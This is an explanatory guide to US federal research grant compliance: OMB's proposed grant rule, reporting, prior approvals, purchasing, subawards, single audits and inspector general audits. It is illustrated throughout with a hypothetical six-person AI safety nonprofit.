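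The limits on publication and conference costs would affect an AI safety group because researchers in the field often present at conferences. Its $20,000 travel budget might depend on the agency approving particular events before the group knew which papers had been accepted. OMB argues that publishing often serves professional or reputational interests and isn't necessary to most awards. That may be true of a housing programme, but a research grant produces little of public value if nobody can read the results. The group could post papers online for free, but it would still need approval to charge a journal's fee to the grant.

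OMB's proposal would abolish fixed amount awards, which spare small recipients routine checks of their actual costs. It would also end fixed amount subawards, which a university might otherwise use to pay the group for agreed results. OMB considers the existing standards too weak to ensure transparency and says agencies apply them inconsistently. Fixed amount awards and subawards made before the rule took effect could continue.

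Several smaller changes would add to the group's work or restrict it:

- It would have to use E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether employees may legally work, for staff hired or working under the award.
- It couldn't use federal money for collaborations with certain foreign countries and entities without an exception. OMB drew on an existing restriction on NASA's dealings with China.
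- It couldn't use the award for public messaging on policy issues unrelated to the project, which could include a campaign for AI regulation.

Other parts of the proposal could help newcomers. OMB wants agencies to reach applicants who have never held a federal award, use short statements of interest before asking for long proposals, and offer more multi-year awards. OMB could also require agencies to report who receives their money, so it can see whether funding is too concentrated. For a group that spends 120 hours or more on each proposal, a short first stage could save more time than the extra payment paperwork would take. But most of these provisions only encourage agencies to act, while the new restrictions would bind recipients.

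### OMB's case and the objections

OMB's main argument is that an agency shouldn't have to keep paying for a project that no longer serves the public. It also points out that the government can already end a procurement contract for its own convenience. Recipients would know about the termination clause when they accepted the money and could plan for it.

The comparison with contracts is only partly convincing. A contractor can include the risk of cancellation in its price and generally recovers reasonable termination expenses. A grant recipient normally earns no profit, and under the proposal the agency would decide whether to cover some of its costs after the termination notice. The government also keeps the supplies already delivered when it cancels an office-supplies contract, but it may get no result from an experiment cancelled halfway.

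To justify closer oversight, OMB cites a 2024 Senate committee report on NSF grants. The committee classified 27 per cent of new grants in 2024 as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion or other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29 per cent in 2021. The House Science Committee Democrats (2026) call the figures fabricated and cite their own staff's criticism of the method. Both reports come from partisan staff, but a more than ninetyfold increase in three years is reason to suspect that the classification affected the result. Even if the figures were right, they would support changing how agencies select projects much more strongly than letting agencies cancel any award.

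Many critics focus on political control. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule would politicise how grants are awarded and cancelled. Universities raised a similar concern about merit, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions*. The California Attorney General (2026) objects that OMB lacks the legal authority to turn guidance into binding government-wide regulation. OMB replies that its power to set financial management policies and requirements gives it that authority.

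Nonprofits and public bodies worry more about planning. In APTA's *Coalition Letter to House Committee on Appropriations* (2026), 105 organisations asked Congress to stop the rule. They warned, as quoted in Passenger Transport's *Coalition Letter Urges a Stop to OMB’s Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Grantmaking*, that agencies could suspend or end grants and change key terms during the work. Under the proposal, an agency could add specific conditions in response to listed risks but would need the recipient's agreement to add others. This limit offers little protection, though, if the agency can end the whole award in its own interest.

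OMB expects modest administrative costs, but AIBS points out that OMB couldn't quantify what the changes would cost. For the hypothetical group, the paperwork would probably cost much less than an interrupted payroll.

### The position in December 2026

OMB had planned to finalise the rule by 1 October, but section 157 of the stopgap funding law barred it from issuing or finalising the rule, or a "substantially similar" one, through 11 December. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to NCUIH's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December* (2026). The House passed it 370 to 48 and the Senate 90 to 6, according to the American Public Power Association. Those votes were on funding the whole government, so they are weak evidence of how many members oppose the rule.

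Section 157 doesn't clearly stop agencies from adopting parts of the proposal on their own. AIBS reports that some are doing so, and wants Congress to make the ban explicitly cover agencies' actions. The draft of NSF's new proposal guide, the *Guidance on Financial Assistance*, originally followed parts of OMB's proposal. But after more than 3,000 comments, NSF removed that material and again listed journal costs among the expenses a budget may include, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies. FASEB had pointed out that refusing to cover publication costs would conflict with NSF's own requirement of immediate public access to results.

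*NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) indicates that NSF's retreat may be temporary. NSF intends to revisit the subject once OMB issues final government-wide requirements.

In early December, Congress was still negotiating the next funding law. Republican Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats support extending the ban, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, but none of the proposed funding bills includes it, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. OMB has nearly 497,000 public comments to consider and has not announced when it will finish. A final rule generally can't take effect until 30 days after publication, so even if the ban expires and OMB publishes the rule the next day, it probably won't apply before about 11 January 2027.

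OMB intends the new rules to apply to awards made after they take effect. An award the hypothetical group accepted before then should therefore stay under the current text, including its termination clause. An agency could still try to add the new terms when it amends the award, for example to extend the project or add money, so the group should read every amendment before accepting the next payment.

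## Running the award: reports, approvals, purchases and partners

Once the hypothetical nonprofit accepts its award, compliance becomes part of its regular work. Researchers have to mention some changes of plan before making them, the operations manager has to collect price quotes before ordering a server, and the group has to report to the agency on fixed dates.

### Reports

Under the current eCFR text, an agency must collect a financial report and a performance report at least once a year. It can't normally ask for either more than once a quarter, but it may require more frequent reports as a specific condition on an award. Quarterly reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends. The group's bookkeeper takes ten days to close the accounts, which leaves the operations manager about 20 days to check the figures and submit the reports.

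The financial report is a standard government-wide form. The performance report compares results with the award's goals and explains any missed goals. For research awards, the agency may ask only for a technical report, so the lead researcher can often reuse text from a paper or an update to donors.

The group must tell the agency about any problem or delay that will affect the project's objectives, and how it plans to deal with it, without waiting for the next report. For example, an AI company might withdraw the model that half the experiments depend on. The group must also report good news this promptly, such as reaching a milestone early or at lower cost.

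### Changes that need approval

A research recipient can change many details without asking. An agency may restrict transfers between budget categories on an award of this size, but only once they add up to more than 10 per cent of the total budget. The hypothetical group could therefore move up to $102,300 between salaries, compute and travel over the year. It needs written approval before it does any of the following:

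- changes the project's scope or objectives, even if the budget stays the same
- replaces a person the award identifies as key
- lets the lead researcher leave the project for more than three months, or cut their time on it by 25 per cent
- gives a partner work that the agency hasn't approved as a subaward

A change of scope is the hardest to recognise. If the group proposed to study deception in single models and now wants to study teams of AI agents, it could describe this as a new method or a new objective. Only a new objective needs approval, but the agency may classify the change differently from the group, so the group should ask the grants officer.

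The limit on reducing the lead researcher's time is also easy to cross by accident. A lead who promised 7.2 months would reach it by working only 5.4, which could happen if an urgent fundraising campaign took up much of the autumn.

Suppose the lead researcher leaves for an AI company after seven months, with two weeks' notice, and a colleague takes over the next day. The operations manager tells the program officer by phone, but nobody writes to the grants officer. Even if the research doesn't suffer, the group has replaced a key person without approval. The agency might only add conditions to the award. If it decided that conditions couldn't fix the problem, it could disallow the related costs, here the new lead's pay for the remaining five months, which is $50,000, or $57,500 with overhead at 15 per cent.

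The group should have written to the agency on the day the lead resigned. Agencies are supposed to answer within 30 days, so even a prompt request could leave the project without an approved lead for two weeks. If the proposal named a second lead researcher, that person would already have the agency's acceptance and could run the project in the meantime.

Unless the award says otherwise, a research recipient may extend the project once, by up to 12 months, without approval. It must notify the agency at least ten days before the end date and give a reason other than having money left over.

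### Purchases

The group needs written purchasing procedures, and its records must explain how it chose each supplier and price. Nobody with a financial interest in a supplier may take part in the choice. The other requirements depend on the price:

| Price of the purchase | What the group must do |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Decide that the price is reasonable and keep the evidence |
| $15,000 to $350,000 | Get quotes from an adequate number of suppliers |
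| Above $350,000 | Give public notice, invite bids or proposals, and analyse the cost or price |

These limits took effect in October 2025 and come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs the government's own purchases. A recipient can raise the first limit to as much as $50,000 if it certifies the higher limit each year. An organisation can justify the increase with a good audit record, but the hypothetical group has never had a Single Audit, so it would have to write an internal risk assessment instead.

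The group can decide how many quotes are adequate unless the agency specifies a number. It has to describe what it needs without unfairly favouring one supplier. For processors, that means stating the memory and speed the experiments require, or asking for a named product "or equivalent". If only one company sells access to the commercial language model under study, the group can buy it without competition, but should record why no other model would do. A contract that pays an outside specialist for hours and materials needs a ceiling price.

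Suppose a researcher finds the $60,000 server at a supplier the group has used before, the operations manager pays for it, and nobody asks for another price. NSF approved the server in the budget, but not the choice of supplier. The price is above any limit the group could certify for itself, and splitting the order into smaller invoices wouldn't help because the limit applies to the whole transaction. NSF could disallow up to the full $60,000. Evidence that other suppliers charged the same would help the group's case, but getting two more quotes would have taken perhaps an hour and avoided the dispute.

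Larger recipients dislike these rules too. University officials interviewed for GAO's *Federal Research Grants* (2016) said new purchasing requirements would force them to hire staff, because more purchases would need some form of competition. GAO recommended more flexibility. Recipients now have some, because they can certify a $50,000 limit. GAO also said the records matter because inspectors general had caught researchers using grant money for personal purchases.

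### Partners

The group must first decide whether each partner is a contractor or a subrecipient. A company that labels model transcripts for many customers is a contractor, so the purchasing rules apply. The university laboratory in the example designs its own experiments and is responsible for part of the funded research, so it is a subrecipient. The group doesn't need competing quotes for the laboratory's $70,000 subaward, but it has to monitor the work.

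Before signing, the group must check in SAM.gov that the government hasn't barred the university from federal awards. The agreement must include 14 items of identifying information, from the award number to the indirect-cost rate. The group then has to assess the university's risk, review its reports, follow up on problems and verify that it has had any required audit. If the university has a current single audit, the group can generally let the federal agency that oversees the audit handle findings that affect the whole university.

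This makes six people responsible for checking a university thousands of times their size, and they also have to accept its negotiated indirect-cost rate. At 55 per cent, about $45,000 of the $70,000 would pay for research and $25,000 for overhead, if all the laboratory's direct costs count towards MTDC.

Working with the university does help with ethics review. The laboratory's study involves human reviewers, and research on people may need approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that examines riskier studies more closely. Most research universities have one, but the group doesn't and would have to pay for an outside board.

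If the group joins a university's award instead, the university assesses the group's risk much as an agency would, and may require extra reports or make site visits. The university can currently pay the group through a fixed amount subaward of up to $500,000 if the agency approves in writing.

### Conflicts of interest and research security

AI safety researchers often have financial ties to the companies whose models they study. A former employee of an AI company may still own its shares. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) lists the threshold for a significant financial interest as $5,000 for the Energy Department and for the health agencies that follow Public Health Service rules, including NIH, and $10,000 for NSF and NASA. NSF requires a formal conflict policy only from organisations with more than 50 employees, so the hypothetical group is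 exempt. It might still ask a board member with no stake in the company to review the researcher's role, because readers could reasonably worry about bias.

Evidence cited by the National Academies suggests that lowering the threshold for disclosing financial interests adds more paperwork than protection against conflicts. After the health agencies cut their threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, 49 per cent of institutions in a survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges reported more disclosures, but the number of actual conflicts they reported to the government rose by only 13 per cent.

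Research-security rules concern foreign influence. A January 2021 presidential memorandum required agencies to create common forms for researchers to disclose their foreign affiliations, appointments and sources of funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added training requirements. Only organisations with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must also run a full security programme that covers areas such as cybersecurity and foreign travel. The group receives far less than that, so its main work is to ensure that each researcher completes the forms and training, and to keep the certificates.

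Recipients are also responsible for preventing and detecting research misconduct, which means fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A university can appoint investigators from another department, but in a six-person group everyone works with the accused, who might be the director. The group should therefore agree in advance on an outsider who could investigate.

### Data and publications

The group can copyright its papers and code, but the government gets a free, permanent licence to use them for federal purposes. The government may also obtain the data that the award produces and let others use it. Agencies can require recipients to deposit their work in a public repository.

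The government's rights to data from the award could conflict with a confidentiality agreement. Suppose an AI company gives the group access to an unreleased model on condition that the transcripts stay private. The rules exclude trade secrets and confidential commercial information from research data requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but the same section has no such exclusion for the government's broader right to data from the award. The group should therefore settle this with the agency and the company before it runs the experiments, or pay for that work with private money.

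### Closing the award

The group has 120 days after the project ends to submit its final reports and pay its remaining bills. If the project ends on 31 December, the deadline is the end of April. The university laboratory's reports are due a month earlier, so the group has about 30 days to include them in its own. The group must also return any unspent cash that it isn't authorised to keep. If it misses the deadline for final reports, the agency must record the failure in SAM.gov, where other agencies can see it.

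The server can outlast the award by several years, and the group may keep using it for the deception project after the federal money ends. As long as the group needs the server for that project or other federally supported work, it must insure and maintain it as it would its own equipment and take an inventory at least every two years. If the server is still worth $40,000 when that need ends, the group could owe the agency the full $40,000, because the award paid the whole price. Some awards waive this claim, so it's worth checking the terms before buying.

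For equipment, the general three-year period for keeping records starts only when the group disposes of the item. If the group sells the server in 2031, it must keep the purchase records until 2034. The agency can disallow costs after closeout as long as it notifies the group within the retention period.

### Who does the work

A university divides these duties among people who do little else. In the hypothetical group, most of them fall to the operations manager:

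| Duty | At a university | In the six-person group | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reports | Lead researcher, with reminders from the grants office | Lead researcher | More awards or shorter reporting periods |
| Financial reports | Research accountants | Bookkeeper and operations manager | More awards or shorter reporting periods |
| Prior approvals | Grants office | Operations manager | Staff turnover and changes of plan |
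| Purchases | Purchasing office | Operations manager, with a researcher approving | More large purchases |
| Subawards | Subaward specialists | Operations manager and lead researcher | More partners |
| Conflicts and security | Compliance office and each researcher | Each researcher and a board member | More researchers |
| Data and publications | Researchers and librarians | Researchers | More papers and datasets |
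| Closeout and records | Research accountants and property staff | Operations manager and bookkeeper | More awards and equipment |

A small group's operations manager may be handling their first award and may not realise that a resignation needs approval. A university's grants office handles hundreds of awards and will probably recognise this.

### What surveys say about the burden

The best-known estimate of the burden comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), in which federal agencies and research institutions test simpler ways of running grants. In its 2018 survey, the latest listed in Masucci's *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (2025), researchers said requirements took up 44.3 per cent of their research time, or about 12 hours a week. The survey included more than 11,000 researchers, according to Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory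 Burdens on Research*. The FDP found that the burden came from many separate requirements rather than a few very onerous tasks.

The share had been 42.3 per cent in both 2006 and 2012. The increase is statistically significant, but it is only about half an hour a week. The number of rules has grown much faster. According to the National Academies, 62 per cent of the regulations and policies that the government adopted or substantially changed between 1991 and 2024 date from 2014 or later. The 2018 survey came too early to measure the effect of the 2021 security memorandum and other recent rules.

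The FDP contacted 53,428 lead researchers for the 2012 round of its survey and got a response rate of 31 per cent. GAO identified several weaknesses in that round. The survey didn't separate federal requirements from universities' own procedures, or administration from scientific writing in proposals and reports, which makes the federal burden look larger than it is. It also left out administrative staff, so it missed much of the work that universities do. Researchers who resent paperwork may also have been more likely to respond.

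The hypothetical group's five researchers spend a combined three full-time years on the project. If they spent 44.3 per cent of that time on requirements, the group would lose 1.3 researcher-years. This estimate is probably too high for the work that follows an award, because the survey also counted work on proposals and because a small group avoids some of the procedures that universities add. The National Academies report that institutions often interpret a rule in the strictest way because they fear breaking it.

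Other features of the group's project suggest a heavier administrative load. The FDP found more administrative work on projects outside physics and mathematics, on research involving people, and among researchers with several grants or more than $500,000 a year in direct costs. The group also has no grants office to do some of this work for its researchers. The survey can't show which of these differences matters most.

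For its own qualitative study, GAO examined nine types of requirement at four agencies and interviewed staff at six universities, and warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere. The universities mainly complained that agencies applied the same requirements differently, asked for too much detail before making an award, and had made some rules more prescriptive. Differences between agencies matter little to a group with one federal award, but would matter more if it won a second from another agency.

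The National Academies' 2025 report makes a similar diagnosis and offers 53 options for reform. It recommends common rules across agencies, lighter requirements for low-risk work and more use of technology. For example, agencies could tolerate minor problems in small transactions, which would help a group that makes mostly small purchases. Progress on earlier proposals has been slow. Congress told OMB in 2016 to set up a board to coordinate research rules, but OMB never did, and the authority for the board expired in 2021.

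### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Dollar estimates come mainly from COGR, the Council on Governmental Relations. Its members are research institutions, more than 230 universities and affiliated medical centres and institutes according to COGR's *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025). The National Academies cite two of its surveys:

| Requirement | Average yearly cost, institutions above $100 million in federal research funds | Average yearly cost, smaller institutions |
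|---|---|---|
| Research-security disclosures | $444,008 | $100,202 |
| NIH data management and sharing | Nearly $1.4 million | Just over $1 million |

The data-sharing costs look largely fixed. An institution with $500 million in federal research funds would pay only about 40 per cent more than one with $50 million, which is 0.3 per cent of funding for the larger institution and 2 per cent for the smaller. Disclosure costs grow more with size, probably because every researcher has to complete the forms, but as a share of funding they are still about twice as high for the smaller institution. COGR (2023) warned that the burden of the data policy could discourage some institutions from taking part in federal research.

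These estimates come from institutions that would benefit from lighter rules, and COGR openly collects such data for its advocacy. The disclosure figures are COGR's projections for the first year, when setting up new systems costs most. Another COGR summary of research-security costs extrapolates to 220 institutions from a survey of only 25, mostly universities with medical centres.

The figures are too uncertain to give a useful estimate for a six-person group. It would pay about $100,000 a year if disclosure costs were fully fixed, and about $2,000 if they were proportional to funding. The cost would probably be much nearer the lower figure, because the group has only five researchers to cover. Surveys rarely include organisations like this one. *Central Midwest Research Security Forum Survey* (Bante and Nichols, 2024) received complete answers from 22 organisations, including 18 public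 universities and three nonprofit research organisations.

Other evidence also suggests that small recipients have high costs for their size. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), one speaker cited COGR data showing actual overhead of 76 per cent at institutions with less than $50 million in federal grants. That figure includes buildings, so compliance accounts for only part of it. An older study of 13 institutions put research compliance at 11 to 25 per cent of research spending, according to a handout from HCCA, an association of compliance professionals.

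For the hypothetical group, the fixed work includes learning the rules, writing the purchasing and conflict-of-interest policies, and renewing registrations. Each award adds its own reports, quotes, approvals and partner checks. Suppose the fixed work takes 200 hours a year and each award takes another 300. With one award, the group spends 500 hours, about a quarter of the operations manager's year. A university might spend 8,000 hours on its fixed work, 40 times as many, but across 500 similar awards that adds only 16 hours to each, for a total of 316 hours per award. A second award would lower the group's average to 400 hours per award but raise the operations manager's compliance work to 800 hours a year.

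## Passing a single audit or an inspector general's audit

The hypothetical nonprofit needs a single audit if it spends $1 million or more of federal money in a fiscal year. The audit follows a fixed timetable and ends in a public report. An inspector general can audit the group at any level of spending, but seldom audits organisations this small.

### The $1 million test

Under the current eCFR text, the test adds up everything an organisation spends from federal awards during its own fiscal year, across all agencies. The total includes overhead and money received as a subaward, but not payments the organisation earns as a contractor. Spending on work counts when the work is done, so a researcher's December salary counts in December even if NSF reimburses it in March. Money for a partner counts when the group pays the partner.

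Any overhead rate above about 12.2 per cent takes the example budget to the threshold if all the spending falls in one fiscal year. If the group's fiscal year is the calendar year and it spends evenly, the results are:

| Arrangement | Federal spending, first year | Federal spending, second year | Single audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% overhead, January to December | $1,023,000 | $0 | First year |
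| 10% overhead, January to December | $982,000 | $0 | None |
| 15% overhead, July to June | $511,500 | $511,500 | None |
| 15% overhead, July to June, followed at once by an identical award | $511,500 | $1,023,000 | Second year |

Charging 10 per cent would cost the group $41,000 of overhead and leave it only $18,000 below the audit threshold, so a $20,000 subaward from a university would put it over. Starting in July would cost nothing. If spending were perfectly even, starting just nine days into the fiscal year would move enough of it into the next year to avoid the audit. Real spending is uneven, so a group this close to the threshold should keep a running total and consider its fiscal year when it proposes a start date.

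A group that crosses the threshold may be able to have a narrower audit. If all its federal research money comes from one agency, it can ask that agency to approve a program-specific audit in advance. This audit covers the federal program and its accounts, but not the whole organization's finances. The auditor still tests the award in basically the same way, so this saves the most for a group whose other funders don't want audited accounts.

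### How the threshold rose

Federal agencies used to require a separate audit of each grant, according to Keating, Gordon and colleagues (2003), in *The Single Audit Act*. Congress passed the act in 1984 to replace these with one audit of the whole organisation, and most nonprofits with government funding came under the system in 1990. The threshold has since risen three times from the level set in the 1990s:

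| Fiscal years covered | Federal spending that triggers an audit |
|---|---|
| From the late 1990s | $300,000 |
| Ending after 31 December 2003 | $500,000 |
| Beginning on or after 26 December 2014 | $750,000 |
| Beginning on or after 1 October 2024 | $1,000,000 |

The last date comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Single Audits FAQs* (2025). The threshold rose faster than inflation between 1997 and 2024, more than tripling while consumer prices roughly doubled.

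The Office of Management and Budget's *Audits of States, Local Governments, and Non-Profit Organizations* (2003) provides the best evidence on the effects of raising the audit threshold. OMB estimated that raising it from $300,000 to $500,000 would relieve almost 6,000 organisations of the audit while exempting less than 0.5 per cent of the federal money covered by the audits. Twenty-eight comments supported the increase and 10 opposed it. Several commenters already wanted $1 million. Opponents worried about fraud and weaker accountability, and OMB replied that agencies could still read reports, visit recipients and investigate anyone they suspected.

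OMB's estimate is a good argument for a high threshold, because thousands of organisations were paying for audits that covered very little money. But it measures only the dollars exempted, and small organisations may be more likely to misspend each dollar.

### Preparing the accounts and choosing an auditor

The group has to prepare financial statements for the whole organisation and a schedule of its federal spending. For the example award, the schedule would be very short, showing $1,023,000 from NSF under the programme's official listing number and $70,000 passed to the university laboratory, with notes on the group's accounting policies and its use of the flat overhead rate. It can still be wrong if the bookkeeper records a cost in the month the cash arrived instead of the month the work took place.

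The group buys the audit under the same rules as its other purchases, so it needs quotes from several firms if the fee is above $15,000. It must explain the scope of the work and ask each firm for its peer review report, in which other accountants assess the quality of the firm's audits. In choosing a firm, the group should consider experience, staffing and peer review results as well as price. The firm that prepared the group's indirect-cost proposal can also do the audit, because the rule against doing both applies only to organisations that recovered more than $1 million of indirect costs in the previous year.

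Audit firms vary widely in their experience with single audits. Keating and colleagues found that small, non-specialist firms performed about half of nonprofit single audits in the late 1990s, averaging two such audits each over the study period. The smallest nonprofits tended to choose these firms. The same paper cites a 1993 study by Copley and Doucet that linked fixed fees to substandard audits, probably because a firm on a fixed fee loses money by testing more. A small group will naturally want a fixed price, so it should ask how many hours the price covers.

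Federal reviewers still find many mistakes in audit reports. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for October 2024 to March 2025 reports that the office found deficiencies in 32 of the 60 single audit packages it reviewed and rejected three as unreliable. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for April to September reports deficiencies in 29 of 55 packages. The deficiencies included late filing, inaccurate spending schedules and missing plans for corrective action. Some are the auditor's errors and some the recipient's, but the recipient has to deal with the agency either way.

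### What the auditor tests

An auditor tests in detail only the federal programmes that qualify as "major programs", which are chosen by size and risk. For an organisation that spends between $1 million and $34 million of federal money, a programme is large if it accounts for more than $1 million. The auditor can skip detailed testing of a large programme only if it was tested in one of the last two audits and no serious problems were found in the latest one.

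The hypothetical group has one programme, worth $1,023,000, and no earlier audits, so its auditor must test the award. At a university with $500 million of federal spending, the auditor treats all the research grants as one programme and tests a sample of transactions, so the same award might go through a single audit without anyone examining any of its invoices.

Organisations with two years of timely, clean single audits count as low-risk, and their auditors need to cover only 20 per cent of federal spending rather than 40. A group with a single one-year award can't earn that status. The rules also list some signs of risk that closely match the example. Programmes that consist mainly of staff pay may be prone to errors in salary charges, and a recipient's first and last years in a programme, which are the same year on a one-year award, may be riskier than the years between.

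For a major program, the auditor first studies the group's internal controls, meaning the procedures that prevent or catch mistakes. OMB's compliance supplement, a guide for auditors, lists the main requirements to test. The auditor then checks enough transactions to give an opinion on whether the group complied. For this award, the auditor would probably trace a sample of salary payments to time records and a sample of cloud invoices to job logs.

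### Findings, publication and the agency's decision

The auditor has to report serious weaknesses in controls, material breaches of the rules, and known or likely fraud. The auditor must also report questioned costs when the known or likely total exceeds $25,000 for one type of requirement. Auditors estimate the likely total from a sample. Suppose the auditor tests $150,000 of the group's $600,000 payroll and finds $7,000 without adequate time records. At the same error rate, the total for the whole payroll would be $28,000, so the auditor would have to report the $7,000.

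An auditor can report a weakness in internal controls as a finding even if every charge was correct. If the operations manager orders goods, approves invoices and requests cash from NSF, the auditor may well report that nobody could have caught an error. If a researcher approves the purchases instead, the group should keep evidence of each approval.

The group must answer each finding in a corrective action plan that names the person responsible and gives a completion date. If it disagrees with a finding, it explains why in the plan. It then files the plan, the auditor's report and the financial statements with the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which publishes them online. Donors and competitors can read all of these, including the accounts for the group's private funding.

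The audit is due 30 days after the group receives the auditor's report or nine months after the fiscal year ends, whichever comes first. The agency that oversees the audit can grant more time if the nine-month limit would be an undue burden. After the clearinghouse accepts the report, NSF has six months to decide whether to uphold each finding about its award and what the group must repay. If the example award ended in December 2027, the audit could be due at the end of September 2028 and NSF's decision at the end of March 2029. By then, the researcher who could explain a disputed charge may have been gone for a year.

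The rules encourage agencies to be lenient with recipients that fix problems quickly. NSF can ask for more documents before it decides, so a missing invoice found late can still reduce the amount a group must repay.

### Paying for the audit

Keating and colleagues describe single audits as rigorous and expensive. They cite a 1992 study by Raman and Wilson, which found that accounting firms absorbed the extra cost of single audits instead of passing it on to their municipal clients. A nonprofit shouldn't rely on this today, because the study is more than thirty years old and a firm has less reason to absorb costs for a client that may need only one such audit.

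Assume that an ordinary audit of the hypothetical group's accounts would cost $15,000 and a single audit $30,000. Federal money would then add $15,000 to the group's audit costs if donors already require the ordinary audit, and $30,000 if they don't. The group would also spend staff time preparing schedules, finding documents and answering questions. Charging 12 per cent overhead to stay under the threshold would cost the group $24,600, so it would save money only if donors don't already require the ordinary audit.

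Under §200.425 of the Uniform Guidance, a recipient can charge federal awards a reasonably proportionate share of the cost of a required single audit. It can't charge them for a single audit that it chose to have while below the threshold. If the group measured the share by spending, $17,100 of the $30,000 fee would be allowable, because the award accounts for 57 per cent of the group's total spending.

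The audit fee is allowable, but NSF won't necessarily pay an extra $17,100 to cover it. A group normally treats an audit of the whole organisation as overhead, and under the flat rate NSF pays $123,000 for overhead regardless of the group's actual overhead. A negotiated rate could include the fee, but the audit takes place in the year after the award, when the group might have no federal project to which it can charge a share of that year's overhead. The fee is therefore hardest to recover for groups with a single short award.

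### What single audits find at small nonprofits

Keating and colleagues matched audit records with tax filings for 11,841 nonprofits, covering 12,654 audits from 1997 to 1999. Compliance was high overall. Auditors gave a clean opinion on the financial statements in 95.8 per cent of cases and reported material noncompliance in only 3 per cent. The results differed by risk status and by the size of the federal award:

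| What the auditor reported | Low-risk organisations | Other organisations | Larger awards | Smaller awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reportable weakness in controls | 9.1% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 17.8% |
| A material weakness, the most serious kind | 1.0% | 9.5% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Material noncompliance | 1.3% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The paper concludes that smaller nonprofits and those new to government grants have significantly more adverse findings. The evidence on newcomers is only suggestive, because the study groups first-time recipients, who can't be low-risk, with experienced organisations that had bad past audits. Auditors also had to test more at organisations that weren't low-risk, so they would have found more problems there even if the underlying error rates were the same.

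The evidence on size is weaker. Smaller awards had more reported weaknesses in controls, but the difference in material noncompliance was only 18 audits and could easily be chance. When the researchers divided the sample by the size of the organisation, auditors reported weaknesses at 1,000 small nonprofits and 987 large ones. A difference of 13 audits between two groups of 6,327 is far too small to be statistically significant, although the paper marks it as such.

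Some organisations may learn from being audited. In a study of local governments that the paper cites, Jakubowski found that by the third and fourth years of single audits, the number of material weaknesses had fallen by 42 per cent in cities but only 13 per cent in counties. A group with a one-year award pays for the first audit and may never benefit from what it learned.

These data predate the Uniform Guidance, and the typical nonprofit in the sample provided human services, not research. The figures still give a rough idea of what a newcomer should expect. About one in four organisations without low-risk status had a reportable weakness in controls, and about one in twenty had materially broken the rules. The hypothetical group is therefore much more likely to need to rewrite a procedure than to face a serious compliance finding.

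### How an inspector general's audit works

An inspector general's auditors usually start with an organisation and then sample its spending. At Cornell, they looked at costs on 781 NSF awards over three years, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They tested about $4.8 million of the $349.9 million that Cornell had claimed, or 1.4 per cent. At Georgetown, where the audit covered 102 awards and $24.2 million of costs, they tested more than $1.9 million, or about 8 per cent. A group with one $1 million award could reasonably expect them to test a much larger share.

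The auditors typically ask for the accounting ledger first and compare it with the cash the recipient drew. They then choose individual charges and ask for each one's invoice, payroll and time records, any approval it needed, and an explanation of how it helped the project. In the six-person group, the operations manager and the researchers would answer these requests.

Auditors questioned about 2.5 per cent of the costs they tested at Cornell and 5.5 per cent at Georgetown. At those rates, auditors who tested the whole example award would question roughly $26,000 or $57,000. Auditors often pick charges that look unusual, so these rates probably overstate how common problems are across all spending.

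The chance of such an audit is low. From October 2024 to March 2026, NSF's inspector general issued seven audits of individual award recipients, all of them universities, while NSF was making thousands of awards a year. The office may have become less able to audit since then. Its budget request for fiscal 2026, *Office of Inspector General (OIG)*, was for $18 million, 26 per cent less than the office received in 2024. The office also temporarily limited its reviews of single audits to high-risk packages.

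Small organisations more often come to an inspector general's attention through an investigation. Anyone, including a former employee, can report a suspicion to the office's hotline, and investigators also search for likely violations themselves. In one such search, they looked for small companies that had taken NSF money for work in the United States but done the work abroad.

The agency that arranges an inspector general's audit must pay for it. Agencies must check for a recent single audit and rely on it as far as it meets their needs. A group that stays just under $1 million saves the cost of a single audit but has no report for an agency to rely on.

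### From a questioned cost to a repayment

To settle a questioned cost, NSF sends the recipient the audit report, considers the recipient's response and drafts a decision. The inspector general's office reviews the draft, and once the two agree, NSF collects the money and checks that the recipient has made the required changes.

Official reports use two similar words for the result. According to NSF's *Management Decisions Made on OIG External Audit Reports* (2026), a cost is "sustained" if NSF agrees that the auditors had a reasonable basis for questioning it. A cost is "disallowed" if the recipient must repay it. The difference can be large:

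| Recipient | Questioned | Sustained | Disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | $1,049,082 | $1,049,082 | $652,397 |
| Columbia University | $661,353 | $661,353 | $87,653 |
| University of Florida | $640,723 | $614,582 | $222,838 |
| Oregon State University | $369,532 | $264,839 | $259,299 |
| Montana State University | $119,241 | $119,241 | $78,101 |
| Brown University | $78,318 | $68,229 | $66,717 |

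Across these six audits, NSF sustained 95 per cent of the questioned costs but disallowed only 47 per cent. Columbia had to repay 13 per cent and Brown 85 per cent. All six were still open in October 2025, so the sample excludes audits that NSF had closed sooner. NSF says it bases disallowances on a detailed review of the rules, its own award files and documents from the recipient, so a recipient can considerably reduce what it owes by finding better evidence after the auditors have left.

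If auditors questioned the hypothetical group's $60,000 server because the group had no competing quotes, it would have to repay about $8,000 or $51,000 at those two extremes. A group without reserves would have trouble planning for a range that wide.

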